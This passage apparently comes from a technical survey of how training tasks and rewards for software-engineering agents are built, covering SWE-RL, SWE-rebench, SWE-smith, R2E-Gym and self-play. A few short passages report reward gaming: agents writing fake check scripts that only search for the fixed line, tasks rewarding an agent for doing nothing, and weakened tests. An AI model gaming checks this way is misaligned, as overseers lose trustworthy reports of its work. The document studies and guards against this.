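Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on 512 original tasks and, separately, on 512 tasks that had passed their audit. The two sets were about equally hard for the model. Training on the original tasks raised its score on the 397 test tasks from 57.2% to 60.2%, and training on the audited ones raised it to 62.6%. On SWE-bench Pro, only the audited tasks helped. These results are averages of three runs. On each benchmark, the best run with original tasks beat the worst run with audited ones, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

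Dropping the tasks that the model never solved, a common shortcut, did not produce a similar gain. GRPO learns almost nothing from those tasks. The harmful tasks are those with a bad test that some attempts pass. In one pandas task, the issue asks for a warning without giving its wording, but the test requires the developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only because they worded it differently. The update therefore favored the developers' phrasing over equally good fixes.

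## SWE-RL: rewarding similarity to the human patch

Pan and colleagues spent 200 hours on preparation and covered only 11 repositories. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), from a team led by Meta, avoided this work by running no code during training. It computed the reward by comparing the text of the model's patch with that of the reference patch. A merged bug fix could then serve as a training task even if nobody could install the project any more.

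### From pull requests to prompts

Wei and colleagues combined GH Archive, a public log of events on GitHub, with copies of 4.6 million repositories to assemble the issue text, discussion and code changes for each merged pull request. They excluded the repositories in SWE-bench, as well as pull requests that came from bots or changed only things like version numbers. About 11 million pull requests remained, nearly 600 times as many as in the SWE-bench training split.

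Many of these pull requests don't fix bugs, so Wei and colleagues selected a smaller set of "seeds" for reinforcement learning. Each seed had to have a linked issue describing a bug and include changes to program files. The prompt for each seed contained the issue text and the full text of several files. They used the reference patch only for scoring.

In early experiments where the prompt contained only files that the developers had changed, Wei and colleagues' model edited every file, as SWE-Llama had. They therefore used another Llama model to identify files that were relevant to each pull request but unmodified, and added those to the prompt.

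### Scoring a patch by its text

The model in training was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. It answered each prompt with some reasoning followed by a list of edits, each consisting of a passage to find and the text to put in its place. A program turned the edits into a patch and calculated the reward:

R = −1 if the answer has the wrong format

R = similarity(model's patch, reference patch) otherwise

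The similarity comes from `difflib`, a module in Python's standard library. It finds the longest stretch of text that two strings share, then repeats the search on the text to either side until nothing more matches. If the shared stretches contain M characters and the two strings together contain T, the similarity is 2M / T. It ranges from 0 for patches with nothing in common to 1 for identical patches.

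In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, and GRPO compared the 16 attempts with one another. Over 1,600 steps, the model made about 819,000 attempts. Pan and colleagues had sampled about 6,000 for their main experiment, each in a running container. Training at this larger scale was practical because comparing two patches as text takes a tiny fraction of the time needed to start a container and run a test suite.

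The SWE-RL model writes its own reasoning before its patch, unlike a model that imitates reference patches. The reward depends only on the final patch, so training reinforces whatever reasoning tends to precede a patch similar to the human one.

Training is single-turn, so the model receives all the files in the prompt and answers once. It can't search the repository, run a command or read an error message. This keeps the set-up simple, since a text comparison needs only a finished patch. But it gives the model no practice in reacting to results, which Wei and colleagues list as a limitation.

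Avoiding installed software doesn't require single-turn training, because an agent can still search and edit files in a bare container. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran several leading models in OpenHands without the project-specific environments. The models' solve rates fell by 3.0 to 13.9 percentage points, so they could still solve many of the tasks.

### A wrong condition that outscores a correct one

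Code that looks similar can behave very differently when it runs. Suppose the reference patch adds the line `if x is None:`, which checks whether the variable `x` is empty. The table compares two other lines with this one.

| Line in the model's patch | Behavior | Shared characters (M) | Total characters (T) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if x is not None:` | opposite | 13 | 30 | 0.87 |
| `if None is x:` | equivalent | 8 | 26 | 0.62 |

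The first line contains every character of the reference in order, plus "not" and a space, so its similarity score drops very little. The second does the same thing as the reference, but its different word order breaks up the matching text and lowers its score more. If these were the only two attempts in a group, GRPO would give the wrong line an advantage of +1 and the correct line −1.

A real patch also contains the removed lines and usually some unchanged lines around them, which raise both scores. If both patches replace `if x:` with the new condition and the comparison includes the removed line, the wrong line still scores higher, at 0.91 to 0.76.

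The reference patch can also be a poor target. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, worked with repairs of failed builds at a company and found that developers often combined a fix with new features, restructuring or style cleanup. Only a small part of such a change removes the error, so a model that makes just that part would score lower on similarity for leaving out the rest. Li and colleagues trimmed each human repair to the necessary parts but still rejected textual similarity as a measure of correctness.

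Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep a model from exploring different solutions that work equally well. The reward can still be useful on average, because an attempt that edits the wrong function shares little text with the reference patch, while one that edits the right lines shares a good deal, even if a detail is wrong. A model trained on this reward therefore probably learns where to make a change better than it learns to get every detail right.

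### Similarity, exact matches and supervised fine-tuning

To measure the effect on repair alone, Wei and colleagues gave each model the files that the reference patch changes and had it write one patch per task in SWE-bench Verified. They compared the SWE-RL model with the model it was trained from, a supervised model and a version trained on a stricter reward. That version received 1 if its patch matched the reference patch exactly and 0 for any other patch in the right format.

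| Model | Answers in the correct format | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B without extra training | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| The same, with a majority vote over 20 answers | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, exact match | 94.2% | 29.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, similarity | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement over the original Llama, from 5.4% to 34.8% of tasks solved, came from learning the answer format, so it is a poor measure of how much better the model became at fixing bugs. Only 12.2% of the original model's answers were usable, and about 44% of those solved their task. Of the SWE-RL model's usable answers, about 36% did. This lower share doesn't mean that training made the model worse at repair, since the original may have managed the format mostly on easy tasks.

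The exact-match version is more informative because its format was nearly as good. Its average reward was still about zero at the end of training, so it hardly ever reproduced a human patch. In most groups, all the correctly formatted attempts must have received a reward of 0, which left GRPO with nothing to compare except the format. The model learned the format and solved 29.0% of the tasks. With the similarity reward, which distinguishes between wrong patches, it solved 34.8%. That difference of 5.8 percentage points is the best evidence that the model learned something about repair from the similarity reward, despite the reward's mistakes on individual lines.

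The supervised model also started from Llama 3.3 70B and used the same seeds. It solved 148 of the 500 tasks, and the SWE-RL model solved 174. Format errors can't explain this gap, since the supervised model made slightly fewer of them.

However, the two models differ in their training data as well as in the training method. The seeds contain no reasoning, so Wei and colleagues had to generate synthetic reasoning for the supervised examples. They also mixed in general coding and dialog data to keep the supervised model versatile. Weak synthetic reasoning could account for some of the gap. A closer test would do the supervised fine-tuning on the SWE-RL model's own attempts, keeping only those most similar to the reference patches.

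### Results outside software engineering

Wei and colleagues also tested whether training on bug fixes changed the model's other abilities. They concluded that reinforcement learning on software data produced general reasoning skills, while supervised fine-tuning made the model worse on average.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Supervised | SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short functions) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
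| BigCodeBench-Hard, instructions (using libraries) | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, code completion | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| CRUXEval, predicting a function's input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval, predicting a function's output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient answer format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

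In mathematics, the SWE-RL model beats the supervised model by 19.7 points under strict scoring, mostly because it follows formatting instructions better. Strict scoring accepts an answer only if it comes after the word "Answer:", and only the SWE-RL model used this format consistently. Lenient scoring also accepts an answer in a box, the usual notation for mathematics problems. Under lenient scoring, the gap shrinks to 2.0 points, and the supervised model moves from well below the original Llama to slightly above it.

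The SWE-RL model gained more on CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can work out what a short function does without running it, and the MATH format problem doesn't explain this gain. It scored 11.1 points higher than the original model at predicting inputs and 13.6 points higher at predicting outputs. A model could also plausibly learn to predict how code behaves by repairing code without running it. However, supervised fine-tuning produced most of the same gain, so reinforcement learning was not essential to it.

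The remaining changes are small. The SWE-RL model's scores for using libraries are identical to the original's, its general knowledge score rose by 0.3 points, and it solved six more of the 164 HumanEval+ problems. The results support the conclusion that training on bug fixes improved the model's understanding of code without damaging its other abilities, which is narrower than the conclusion Wei and colleagues drew. The supervised model got worse at several coding tests, but it was trained on a different mix of data, so it is hard to attribute the decline to the training method.

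### How 500 patches per task produced the 41.0% score

SWE-RL is best known for a model that solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, the highest score at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The model was run in Agentless Mini, a harness that takes every task through the same fixed stages. The model first uses the repository's file list to name the files that probably need changing. It then writes 500 candidate patches and tests meant to reproduce the bug. The harness runs tests on the candidates, ranks them and submits one.

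SWE-RL used no environments in training, but choosing the final patch required running code in a working installation of each test project. Jimenez and colleagues had prepared these installations by hand for the SWE-bench test tasks. On a project that nobody can install, the model could still write patches, but the harness would have to choose among them without test results.

The number of candidates made a large difference:

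| Candidate patches per task | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 33.6% | 35.6% | 37.0% | 40.0% | 40.6% | 41.0% |

These results used 30 samples of generated tests per task. With 500 candidates and a single test sample, the model solved 38.8% of the tasks. Increasing the test samples from 20 to 30 did not improve the results. Wei and colleagues note that this much sampling may be impractical for projects where running code takes a lot of compute.

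The large number of candidates also makes comparisons with other systems difficult. GPT-4o solved 38.8% in the original Agentless harness, and the SWE-RL model surpassed that score only with more than 80 candidates. SWE-Gym's best agent solved 32.0% with 16 attempts per task, but it was less than half the size of the SWE-RL model and had to navigate the repository on its own.

Wei and colleagues also trained an early version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model extensively on the raw pull requests, and it solved 31.0% with the Agentless Mini harness. This is close to SWE-Gym's result with a model four times the size, although the harnesses differ.

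Newer models such as Qwen3.5-9B, which is about an eighth the size of the SWE-RL model, have surpassed all these scores. Zeng, Shi and colleagues raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 59.6% to 62.0% by training it with a learned judge instead of tests.

### Later tests of the similarity reward

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) applied the similarity reward to a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write patches, which largely removes the format problem. Training raised the model's solve rate on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over four runs, from 41.7% to 42.6% when it was given the right files, and from 38.8% to 41.2% when it was given four files chosen by a search. The larger gain with searched files may come from practice at ignoring irrelevant ones, because the training prompts included files that needed no change.

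These gains are far smaller than the jump from 5.4% to 34.8% in the original experiment, which fits the view that the format explained much of that jump. The researchers also found that similarities below 0.5 were unreliable. Replacing them with 0 raised the two scores slightly, to 42.8% and 41.6%. This makes sense because unrelated patches in the same programming language share some text by chance, so small differences between low similarities probably mean little.

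The same experiment included a reward from a language model that judged whether two patches had the same meaning. The model trained with this reward solved 43.0% of tasks when given the right files and 42.3% when given files found by search. Such a judge should accept `if None is x:` as a correct fix, yet these scores were only 0.4 and 1.1 points higher than with text comparison. Either such cases are uncommon in training or the judge makes other mistakes that offset much of its advantage.

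Results for a successor model suggest that single-turn repair training does little for an agent. According to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), most of the training tasks still had no executable environment, so a language model again judged the patches. Training raised the model's score from 41.9% to 44.3% in Agentless Mini, which resembles the training set-up, but only from 49.8% to 50.8% in OpenHands, where the model works over many turns.

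Meta later went back to running tests. *CWM* (2025) describes a Meta model that learned to repair code over as many as 128 turns in a real environment. An attempt that passes the hidden tests gets a reward of 1. A failed attempt gets 0 if its similarity to the reference patch is above 0.5, and −1 otherwise. Under this rule, the equivalent condition from the earlier example would get the full reward because it passes the tests, and the opposite condition would get at most 0.

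Similarity has a more limited purpose here, helping with tasks that the model can't yet solve. Even when every attempt in a group fails the tests, the CWM reward distinguishes attempts that came close to the human patch from those that did not. Early experiments showed a benefit, and the researchers suggest that the reward helps the model locate bugs more precisely. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, a self-play method from late 2025, goes further in the same direction. It needs no human-written issues or tests, but it requires containers with the source code and its dependencies installed.

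## SWE-rebench: automatic collection from pull requests

Pan and colleagues had spent about 18 hours per repository on installation. A team at Nebius, the cloud company behind the earlier set of 6,415 tasks, used language models for this work. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) presented 21,336 runnable Python tasks from 3,468 repositories, nearly nine times as many tasks as SWE-Gym and more than 300 times as many repositories. Its 2026 successor, SWE-rebench V2, has 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages.

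### The first version: installation recipes

Badertdinov and colleagues started with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues, all from repositories written mostly in Python. They kept the merged ones that resolved a single issue, changed both tests and other code, and touched at most 15 files. About 153,400 candidates remained.

SWE-rebench then grouped each project's candidate tasks by software version and looked for one set-up per version. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, picked out the files most likely to explain how to install the project, such as the README. It used them to write a recipe listing the Python version, the packages to install, and the commands for installing the project and running its tests. A script carried out the recipe in a container. If something failed, the model read the error log and corrected the recipe, but it never ran commands or explored the container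 itself.

The model wrote up to three recipes per task, and at least one task worked in 31% of the repositories. For each working set-up, the script recorded the exact version of every package so that later rebuilds can use the same ones. This prevents the kind of breakage that a new version of Jinja2 caused in old copies of Sphinx.

The team also tried an agent that worked inside the container. On 18 SWE-bench tasks, the agent set up 8 in a single try. The recipe method set up 6 with one recipe, 8 with three and 9 with ten, and it used less computing power. The team chose recipes, though 18 tasks were too few to show which method was better.

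To help users filter the tasks, Badertdinov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the human reviews behind SWE-bench Verified to predict whether each task had a clear issue, fair tests and high difficulty. Its predictions about issue clarity were right for 79% of held-out examples, slightly below the 80% achieved by always giving the more common answer. Its predictions about the tests were more useful, with 67% right compared with 56% for the same baseline.

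Automatic collection can also supply test tasks that are newer than the model, which reduces contamination. The December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 35.2% of SWE-bench Verified but only 21.9% of the SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. Memorized fixes may explain some of this gap, but the new tasks had also received less human checking.

### How V2 builds a task

V2 starts from GH Archive, the public log that SWE-RL also used, and copies of the repositories. Because each repository needs its own installation, V2 skips those likely to yield few tasks. Repositories in common languages such as Python, Java and Go need at least 25 stars and 15 closed issues, while those in rarer languages need at least 10 stars and one closed issue. For Python, this rule removed 80% of the repositories but only 18% of the candidate tasks.

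An agent then installs each project. The agent is Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, running in a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent. It starts in a container that already has the programming language and common tools. It reads the project's documentation and the scripts for its automatic checks, tries to install the software, runs the tests and tries to fix any errors. This takes about 25 turns on average. The agent then writes a file with the installation commands that worked and a command that runs all the tests and prints each test's name and result.

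In compiled languages such as C++, the commands must also rebuild the program after each patch. Otherwise the tests would run the old program, and the fix would seem to have no effect.

Jimenez and colleagues wrote programs by hand to read the test results. In V2, a language model writes these programs from sample output and gets up to five more attempts if a program fails on other logs.

The agent works only on the snapshot for each repository's newest task, and the pipeline reuses the agent's commands for that repository's other snapshots. For each task, the pipeline runs the project's full test suite, including the new tests, before and after applying the reference patch. It keeps the task only if at least one test fails before the patch and passes after it. The team ran this validation three times and dropped any task with a test whose result differed between runs.

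Finally, three language models (gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2) judge whether the issue is clear enough to implement. Their input also includes the reference patch and the tests. A task stays only if all three judge the issue clear enough.

These judges probably let many vague issues through. The team tested its prompt against the human reviews behind SWE-bench Verified. Of the issues that a judge rejected, 83% were underspecified according to the reviewers, but the judge rejected only 10% of all the underspecified issues. The human standard was strict because it used the harshest of three reviewers' scores.

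*SWE-rebench V2* reports that a "consensus" of three judges caught only 6% of vague issues, while a single judge with the same prompt caught 22%. Three judges should catch more than one if any of them can reject an issue, so the team probably tested a rule that required all three to reject it.

### From 29.5 million pull requests to 32,079 tasks

| Stage | Pull requests | Repositories | Pull requests kept from the previous stage |
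|---|---|---|---|
| All collected | 29,511,758 | 145,306 | – |
| With tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 | 29% |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 50,797 | 9% |
| After repository filters | 583,809 | 21,692 | 72% |
| Runs and has a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 4,006 | 7% |
| Clear issue | 33,049 | 3,701 | 80% |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 3,617 | 97% |

About one pull request in 920 became a task. The requirement for a linked issue removed 91% of the pull requests with tests, although many of those removed may contain good changes. To recover some of them, the team had a language model write a problem description from the pull request's text and patch. The team did this only in repositories with a working set-up, and added more than 120,000 tasks.

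The team considers these extra tasks less reliable because the model that writes their descriptions has seen the patch and may reveal the solution. In a sample of 509 descriptions, an AI judge found that 23% leaked some detail of the implementation and 2.4% explicitly leaked the solution.

The other large loss came from running the code, a step that only 7% of the candidates passed. Only 4,006 of the 21,692 repositories produced a working task. If the candidates were spread evenly, those 4,006 repositories would have held about 108,000 candidates, so well over half of these failed even though the set-up worked for at least one task in the same repository. One likely reason is that commands written for the newest snapshot often don't work on older ones. The first version of SWE-rebench made a set-up for each software version and turned 14% of its candidates into tasks, though it handled only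 Python.

The setup agent's model calls cost about 9 cents per repository, or roughly $1,900 in total, at typical commercial prices. Machine time was a larger burden, as the 583,809 container builds took about 26,400 job-hours, or 49 minutes for each task the team kept.

The finished images take up 26.36 TiB, or about 0.9 GB per task, compared with 2.5 GB in SWE-Gym. The V2 images share base layers that contain the language and common tools, and many V2 projects may also have fewer dependencies than those in SWE-Gym.

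### The value of trying again

The Nebius team tested its setup methods on 103 tasks for which people had already written working setup instructions. The tasks came from different repositories and covered ten languages. An automatic setup counted as correct only if it produced the same fail-to-pass tests as the human one. The table shows the share of tasks with at least one correct setup after one, three or ten tries.

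| Method | One try | Three tries | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes without interaction, 480-billion-parameter model | 12.1% | 14.2% | 15.7% |
| Agent, 30-billion-parameter model | 17.4% | 30.5% | 46.1% |
| Agent, 480-billion-parameter model | 27.1% | 44.4% | 62.7% |

The small model working interactively did better than the much larger one writing recipes. Extra tries hardly helped the recipe method, perhaps because each try drew on similar files and repeated the same wrong assumptions. An interactive agent can discover a missing system library by hitting the error, and its next try may take a different route.

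V2 used only one try per repository to save computing. In the experiment, three tries set up over 60% more tasks than one did. Two more tries per repository would add less than $4,000 in model calls at V2's prices, plus machine time to validate the extra tasks. Much of the loss in V2 therefore comes from the choice to save computing, and many of the discarded projects can probably run.

*EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) also found that retrying after failure helps. Its system plans an installation, writes the instructions for building a container, runs them and revises them after each failure. Across four models, it built working environments for an average of 43.5 of 54 repositories, compared with 23.5 for the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code using the same models.

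But the models were old, from GPT-4.1 mini to Claude Opus 4, so the advantage may be smaller with current models. The general agents also stopped much sooner. With Claude Opus 4, an average run cost $0.58 in Claude Code and $10.50 in EnvAgent. Some of the advantage may come from spending more on each repository.

### Faults that remain in V2

To look for flaws in the V2 tasks, the Nebius team had seven models attempt 300 of them three times each. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in 25.2% of its attempts. The team then read the trajectories to see which failures were the models' fault.

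Some tests required a function or class name that the issue never mentioned, as in the Pylint task from SWE-bench Verified. V2 therefore includes a description of the functions and classes that each task's new tests call, which researchers can add to the prompt. Other tasks had coupled tests, where a model fixed the issue but broke a test in a seemingly unrelated part of the project. The team does not always count this as a flaw, because the fix may have caused new damage. Some issues also relied on linked material, such as a design document on a website, that the agent might be unable to open.

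Based on these findings, gpt-oss-120b labeled every task in V2 as clean or as having one of seven faults. The four faults not mentioned above are vague requirements, unrelated changes in the reference patch, unstated specialist knowledge and tests hidden inside ordinary source files.

The labels predict quite well whether a model will solve a task. In a comparison of clean and flagged tasks with a similar mix of languages and patch sizes, GLM-4.7 solved 34% of the clean tasks and 6% of the flagged ones within three tries, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28% and 8%.

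However, the labeling model may also flag tasks that are merely hard, so a low success rate doesn't prove that a task is unfair. The model read the issue, tests and patch without running anything, unlike the judges that Zhang and colleagues used on SWE-Gym.

*SWE-rebench V2* includes no reinforcement-learning run, so it doesn't show whether removing the flagged tasks produces a better agent. The team explains that a convincing run in many programming languages would have needed much more infrastructure. Other projects have trained agents on SWE-rebench tasks. For example, Nebius trained its own agent on the first version of the dataset.

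### Larger collections and cheaper environments

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger collection than V2, with 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories. Alibaba's Qwen team built the collection with a model trained for the purpose. Their pipeline turned about 76% of the issue-linked candidates into tasks, compared with 7% in V2.

Much of this difference probably comes from how the two teams build and count tasks. In SWE-Universe, an agent works on each pull request separately and can revise its work for up to 100 turns. It must produce a script that fails before the reference patch is applied and passes afterward, and it may write its own tests if the developers' tests are hard to run. Chen and colleagues don't describe repeating runs to remove unstable tests or requiring the script to run the project's full test suite.

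This freedom also allows cheating. An agent can write a script that only searches the source code for the corrected line. Such a script distinguishes the old code from the new without running either, and would reject a correct fix that was worded differently. Chen and colleagues therefore had a language model inspect each script and reject the fakes while the agent was still working. On 320 test cases, Claude Opus 4.5 produced scripts that distinguished the two versions in 85.0% of cases, or 77.8% excluding fakes. For the Qwen team's own model, excluding fakes lowered the rate from 82.5% to 78.4%.

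The larger collection seems about as good as the first SWE-rebench. An AI judge that agreed with human labels 79% of the time found a similar share of high-quality tasks in both. Chen and colleagues also used their tasks for reinforcement learning, after removing those that were too easy or too hard for the model. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from about 32% to a peak of 42% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 test tasks in languages other than Python. This is good evidence that the automatic tests provide a usable reward. But there was no comparison run on fewer tasks, so we can't tell how much a model gains from having 800,000.

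*Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids installing old versions of a project. It takes a recent version that already runs and undoes an old bug fix or feature in it, by reversing the original patch if possible. If the code has changed too much, a program looks for the matching passage, and if that fails, an agent rewrites the code. The tests must pass on the current version, fail after the change is undone and pass again after it is restored.

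This produced 900 tasks from 1,130 candidates. The agent's rewriting produced two-thirds of these tasks. Four coding agents solved 41.1% of the original tasks and 41.1% of the reconstructed ones, so moving tasks to newer code did not change their overall difficulty. The yield is not comparable with V2's because most of the candidates came from existing benchmarks and all already had runnable checks.

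Sharing one modern environment among many tasks cut storage by 71% and setup time by 58%, but total spending fell by only 11%. Sharing could still save a considerable amount on large collections. Qi and colleagues report that daVinci-Env's 45,320 environments cost about $891,000 to build, or nearly $20 each.

### Number, quality or variety

The main shortage is no longer of runnable tasks. The Chinese company Z.ai built more than 10,000 software-engineering environments for its GLM-5 model, about four times the number of tasks in SWE-Gym. In July 2026, the company Prime Intellect pooled 23 public datasets containing about 365,000 agent tasks. According to its *Scaling Agentic RL*, about 198,000 of these are software-engineering tasks, and the rest involve terminal use or web search. About 83,500 of the software tasks come from SWE-smith, which plants bugs in working code.

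Prime Intellect reran the reference patches on its own systems and kept 6,275 of V2's 32,079 tasks. It removed entire languages whose images were mostly broken, as well as tasks with unstable results. It may also have removed some working tasks, so the faulty share of V2 could be lower than 80%. Three identical runs at Nebius did not guarantee that a task would work elsewhere. The total of 198,000 still counts all of V2.

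Another multilingual set, Multi-SWE-RL, shrank from 4,703 tasks to 2,232. In some of the removed tasks, the tests passed before anyone had changed the code, so an agent could earn the reward by doing nothing.

The strongest evidence for a shortage of high-quality tasks comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection's account of training its Beam model. Reflection gathered several million tasks across all subjects, including mathematics and web search, and kept nearly one million. For software engineering, it combined its own tasks with purchased ones and public sets such as SWE-Gym and V2.

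Reflection's checks went further than running the reference patch. One AI judge looked for reasonable solutions that the tests would reject, and it wrote and ran one where practical. Another tried to write incomplete solutions that would pass. Reflection also removed tasks that a reference model solved reliably. It found that public tasks had been useful early on but needed extensive filtering for large-scale training. Purchased tasks were difficult and of high quality, but expensive.

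The article *Exploring Environments Hub* describes an emerging market for proprietary environments and warns that open models could fall behind without a good public alternative. The SWE-Universe and V2 results suggest that a large public supply can be built cheaply. Matching the quality of purchased tasks is harder because each task needs extra work, such as writing and running alternative solutions.

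The tasks are becoming more varied, but clear gaps remain. Python makes up only 22% of V2, and Go nearly 21%. C and C++ are still difficult. The Qwen team's model succeeded on 57.5% of those projects in its benchmark, compared with 85.4% for Python. Most V2 tasks are also fairly small, with a median of three changed files and 34 changed lines. The pipeline requires a project to run in a single container, so V2 leaves out systems that need several services or an external database.

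Private code may be another gap. When Qi and colleagues applied their method to 11 private industrial repositories, the best model solved only 14.6% of the tasks within three tries. The low score could be due to unfamiliar code or to a larger share of unfair tasks.

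## Tasks generated from working code: SWE-smith, R2E-Gym and CodeMidas

The Nebius pipelines lost most of their candidates because old versions of projects would not run. Researchers can avoid much of this loss by starting from a version that works, as Change2Task does. They install a project once, usually in a recent version, and then damage or remove different parts of its code to create up to hundreds of tasks. The original code is the known solution to each task, and the project's own tests can often provide the reward.

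However, artificial bugs may differ from the ones developers make, and descriptions written by a language model may differ from the ones users write. An agent trained on such tasks might therefore do poorly on real issues.

### SWE-smith: breaking code that works

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) made 50,137 tasks from 128 popular Python projects. Several of them had also worked on SWE-bench, which finds a task first and then tries to build an environment for it. For SWE-smith, they built the environment first. An agent had up to 100 steps to install the latest version of each project and run its tests. A person then checked the installation commands and confirmed that more than 80% of the tests passed. The 128 projects include none of the 12 SWE-bench test projects.

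Yang and colleagues created bugs in five ways:

| Method | How it makes a bug | Candidates that break a test | Tasks | Median lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modification | A language model deliberately puts a mistake into a function | 56.0% | 17,887 | 3 |
| Rewriting | A language model writes a function again from its header and description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 24 |
| Rule-based change | A program changes an operator, removes a loop or makes a similar edit | 40.2% | 15,641 | 5 |
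| Combination | A program merges several bugs from the same file or module | 96.9% | 10,092 | 11 |
| Reversed pull request | A language model undoes an old pull request in the current code | 33.8% | 2,344 | 14 |

In the rewriting method, nobody asks the model for a bug. It tries to write a correct function, and any mistakes are accidental.

A program then runs the project's tests on each candidate and keeps it only if at least one test that used to pass now fails. Those failing tests become the fail-to-pass tests. This check discards bugs in code that the project never tests, and the program also discards bugs that make the tests run for more than two minutes.

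Finally, a language model writes the issue text from the patch that introduced the bug, the code of one broken test and the output of the test run. The text includes a short piece of code that reproduces the problem.

The whole set cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of human work, or roughly nine minutes per project, compared with 18 hours per project for SWE-Gym. That price covers issue texts for only about 10,000 of the bugs. Writing the rest, at 2.5 cents each, would add about $1,000. All tasks from a project share one container image, so the images take up 295 GB, or about 2.3 GB per project. SWE-Gym needs about that much for every task.

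Yang and colleagues tested the data with rejection fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. They trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on 5,016 successful trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.8% to 40.2%. Some of this gain comes from the stronger teacher. In a closer comparison with SWE-Gym, they used 500 trajectories from older teachers and reached 28.2%, against 20.6% for the SWE-Gym model, though the two models were run in different harnesses.

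SWE-smith also compared four types of bug by training a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 507 trajectories of each. Reversed pull requests gave the best score (9.2%), followed by rewriting (8.8%) and rule-based changes (8.6%). Deliberate mistakes by a language model gave only 5.7%, although they make up more than a third of the dataset. With the number of trajectories held at 700, drawing them from more projects helped, but the gains shrank as projects were added.

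### R2E-Gym: commits without issues or tests

SWE-smith depends on tests that a project already has. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write the missing tests as well as the descriptions. It started from commits, the saved changes in a project's history. Most commits have no linked issue, so pipelines like SWE-rebench can't use them.

A filter first selected commits that looked like fixes or improvements and edited at most five program files and 100 lines. If a commit came with tests, Jain and colleagues looked for fail-to-pass tests among them. Otherwise, a model that was shown the developers' change wrote new fail-to-pass tests.

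A model writes the description by back-translation, working backward from a solution to the problem it solves. Models given only the code change tended to write vague descriptions, so Jain and colleagues added the failing tests and their output to the prompt, since human bug reports often contain similar details. In one resulting issue, aiohttp, a Python library for web services, rejects a route name with both a dot and a colon. The issue includes a few lines of code and the exact error message.

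R2E-Gym still has the problem of installing old versions, because each task uses the code as it stood at a past commit. Jain and colleagues wrote scripts that try combinations of library versions until a build succeeds, a process they call semi-manual and hard to scale. This may be why the training portion covers only 10 projects.

R2E-Gym has 8,135 tasks, of which 4,578 remain after removing projects that are also in SWE-bench. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on 3,321 successful trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The resulting agent solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.6% for SWE-Gym's agent, which used the same base model, but it was trained on nearly seven times as many trajectories. It reached 51.0% when generated tests and a trained verifier together chose among 26 attempts. The DeepSWE agent was later trained on R2E-Gym tasks with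 reinforcement learning.

### Self-play: one model plants bugs and repairs them

A fixed set of tasks may become too easy as a model improves. In Self-play SWE-RL, the method from Meta that needs no human-written issues or tests, a single model keeps making new tasks for itself. The model alternates between planting bugs and repairing them, and reinforcement learning trains it to do both.

To plant a bug, the model explores an installed project and works out how to run its tests. It then submits one patch that breaks the code and another that removes or weakens the tests that would catch the bug. It also submits a script to run the tests, a program to read their results and a list of the test files.

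The model starts the repair from the damaged code with the weakened tests. Instead of an issue, it gets the second patch in reverse, which shows the missing tests it has to satisfy. The original tests are restored before grading, so editing the tests doesn't help. If a repair fails, the resulting code can become a new task with a more complicated bug.

Every planted bug must pass several automatic checks. For example, enough tests must pass on the original code and fail on the damaged code, and weakening the tests must hide some of those failures. Each damaged file must also contribute to the failures, which a program checks by restoring one file at a time and seeing whether at least one failing test passes again.

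The reward for planting a bug depends on *s*, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

r = −1 if the bug fails the checks

r = −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1

r = 1 − 1.8s otherwise

With eight attempts per bug, one success gives a reward of 0.775, four give 0.1 and seven give −0.575. Aiming for exactly one success is risky, because the model may get none and receive −0.8. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the expected reward for a valid bug is

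1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

This is highest when *p* is about 0.26. The reward therefore favors bugs that the model currently repairs about a quarter of the time. At that rate, about 91% of eight-attempt groups contain at least one success.

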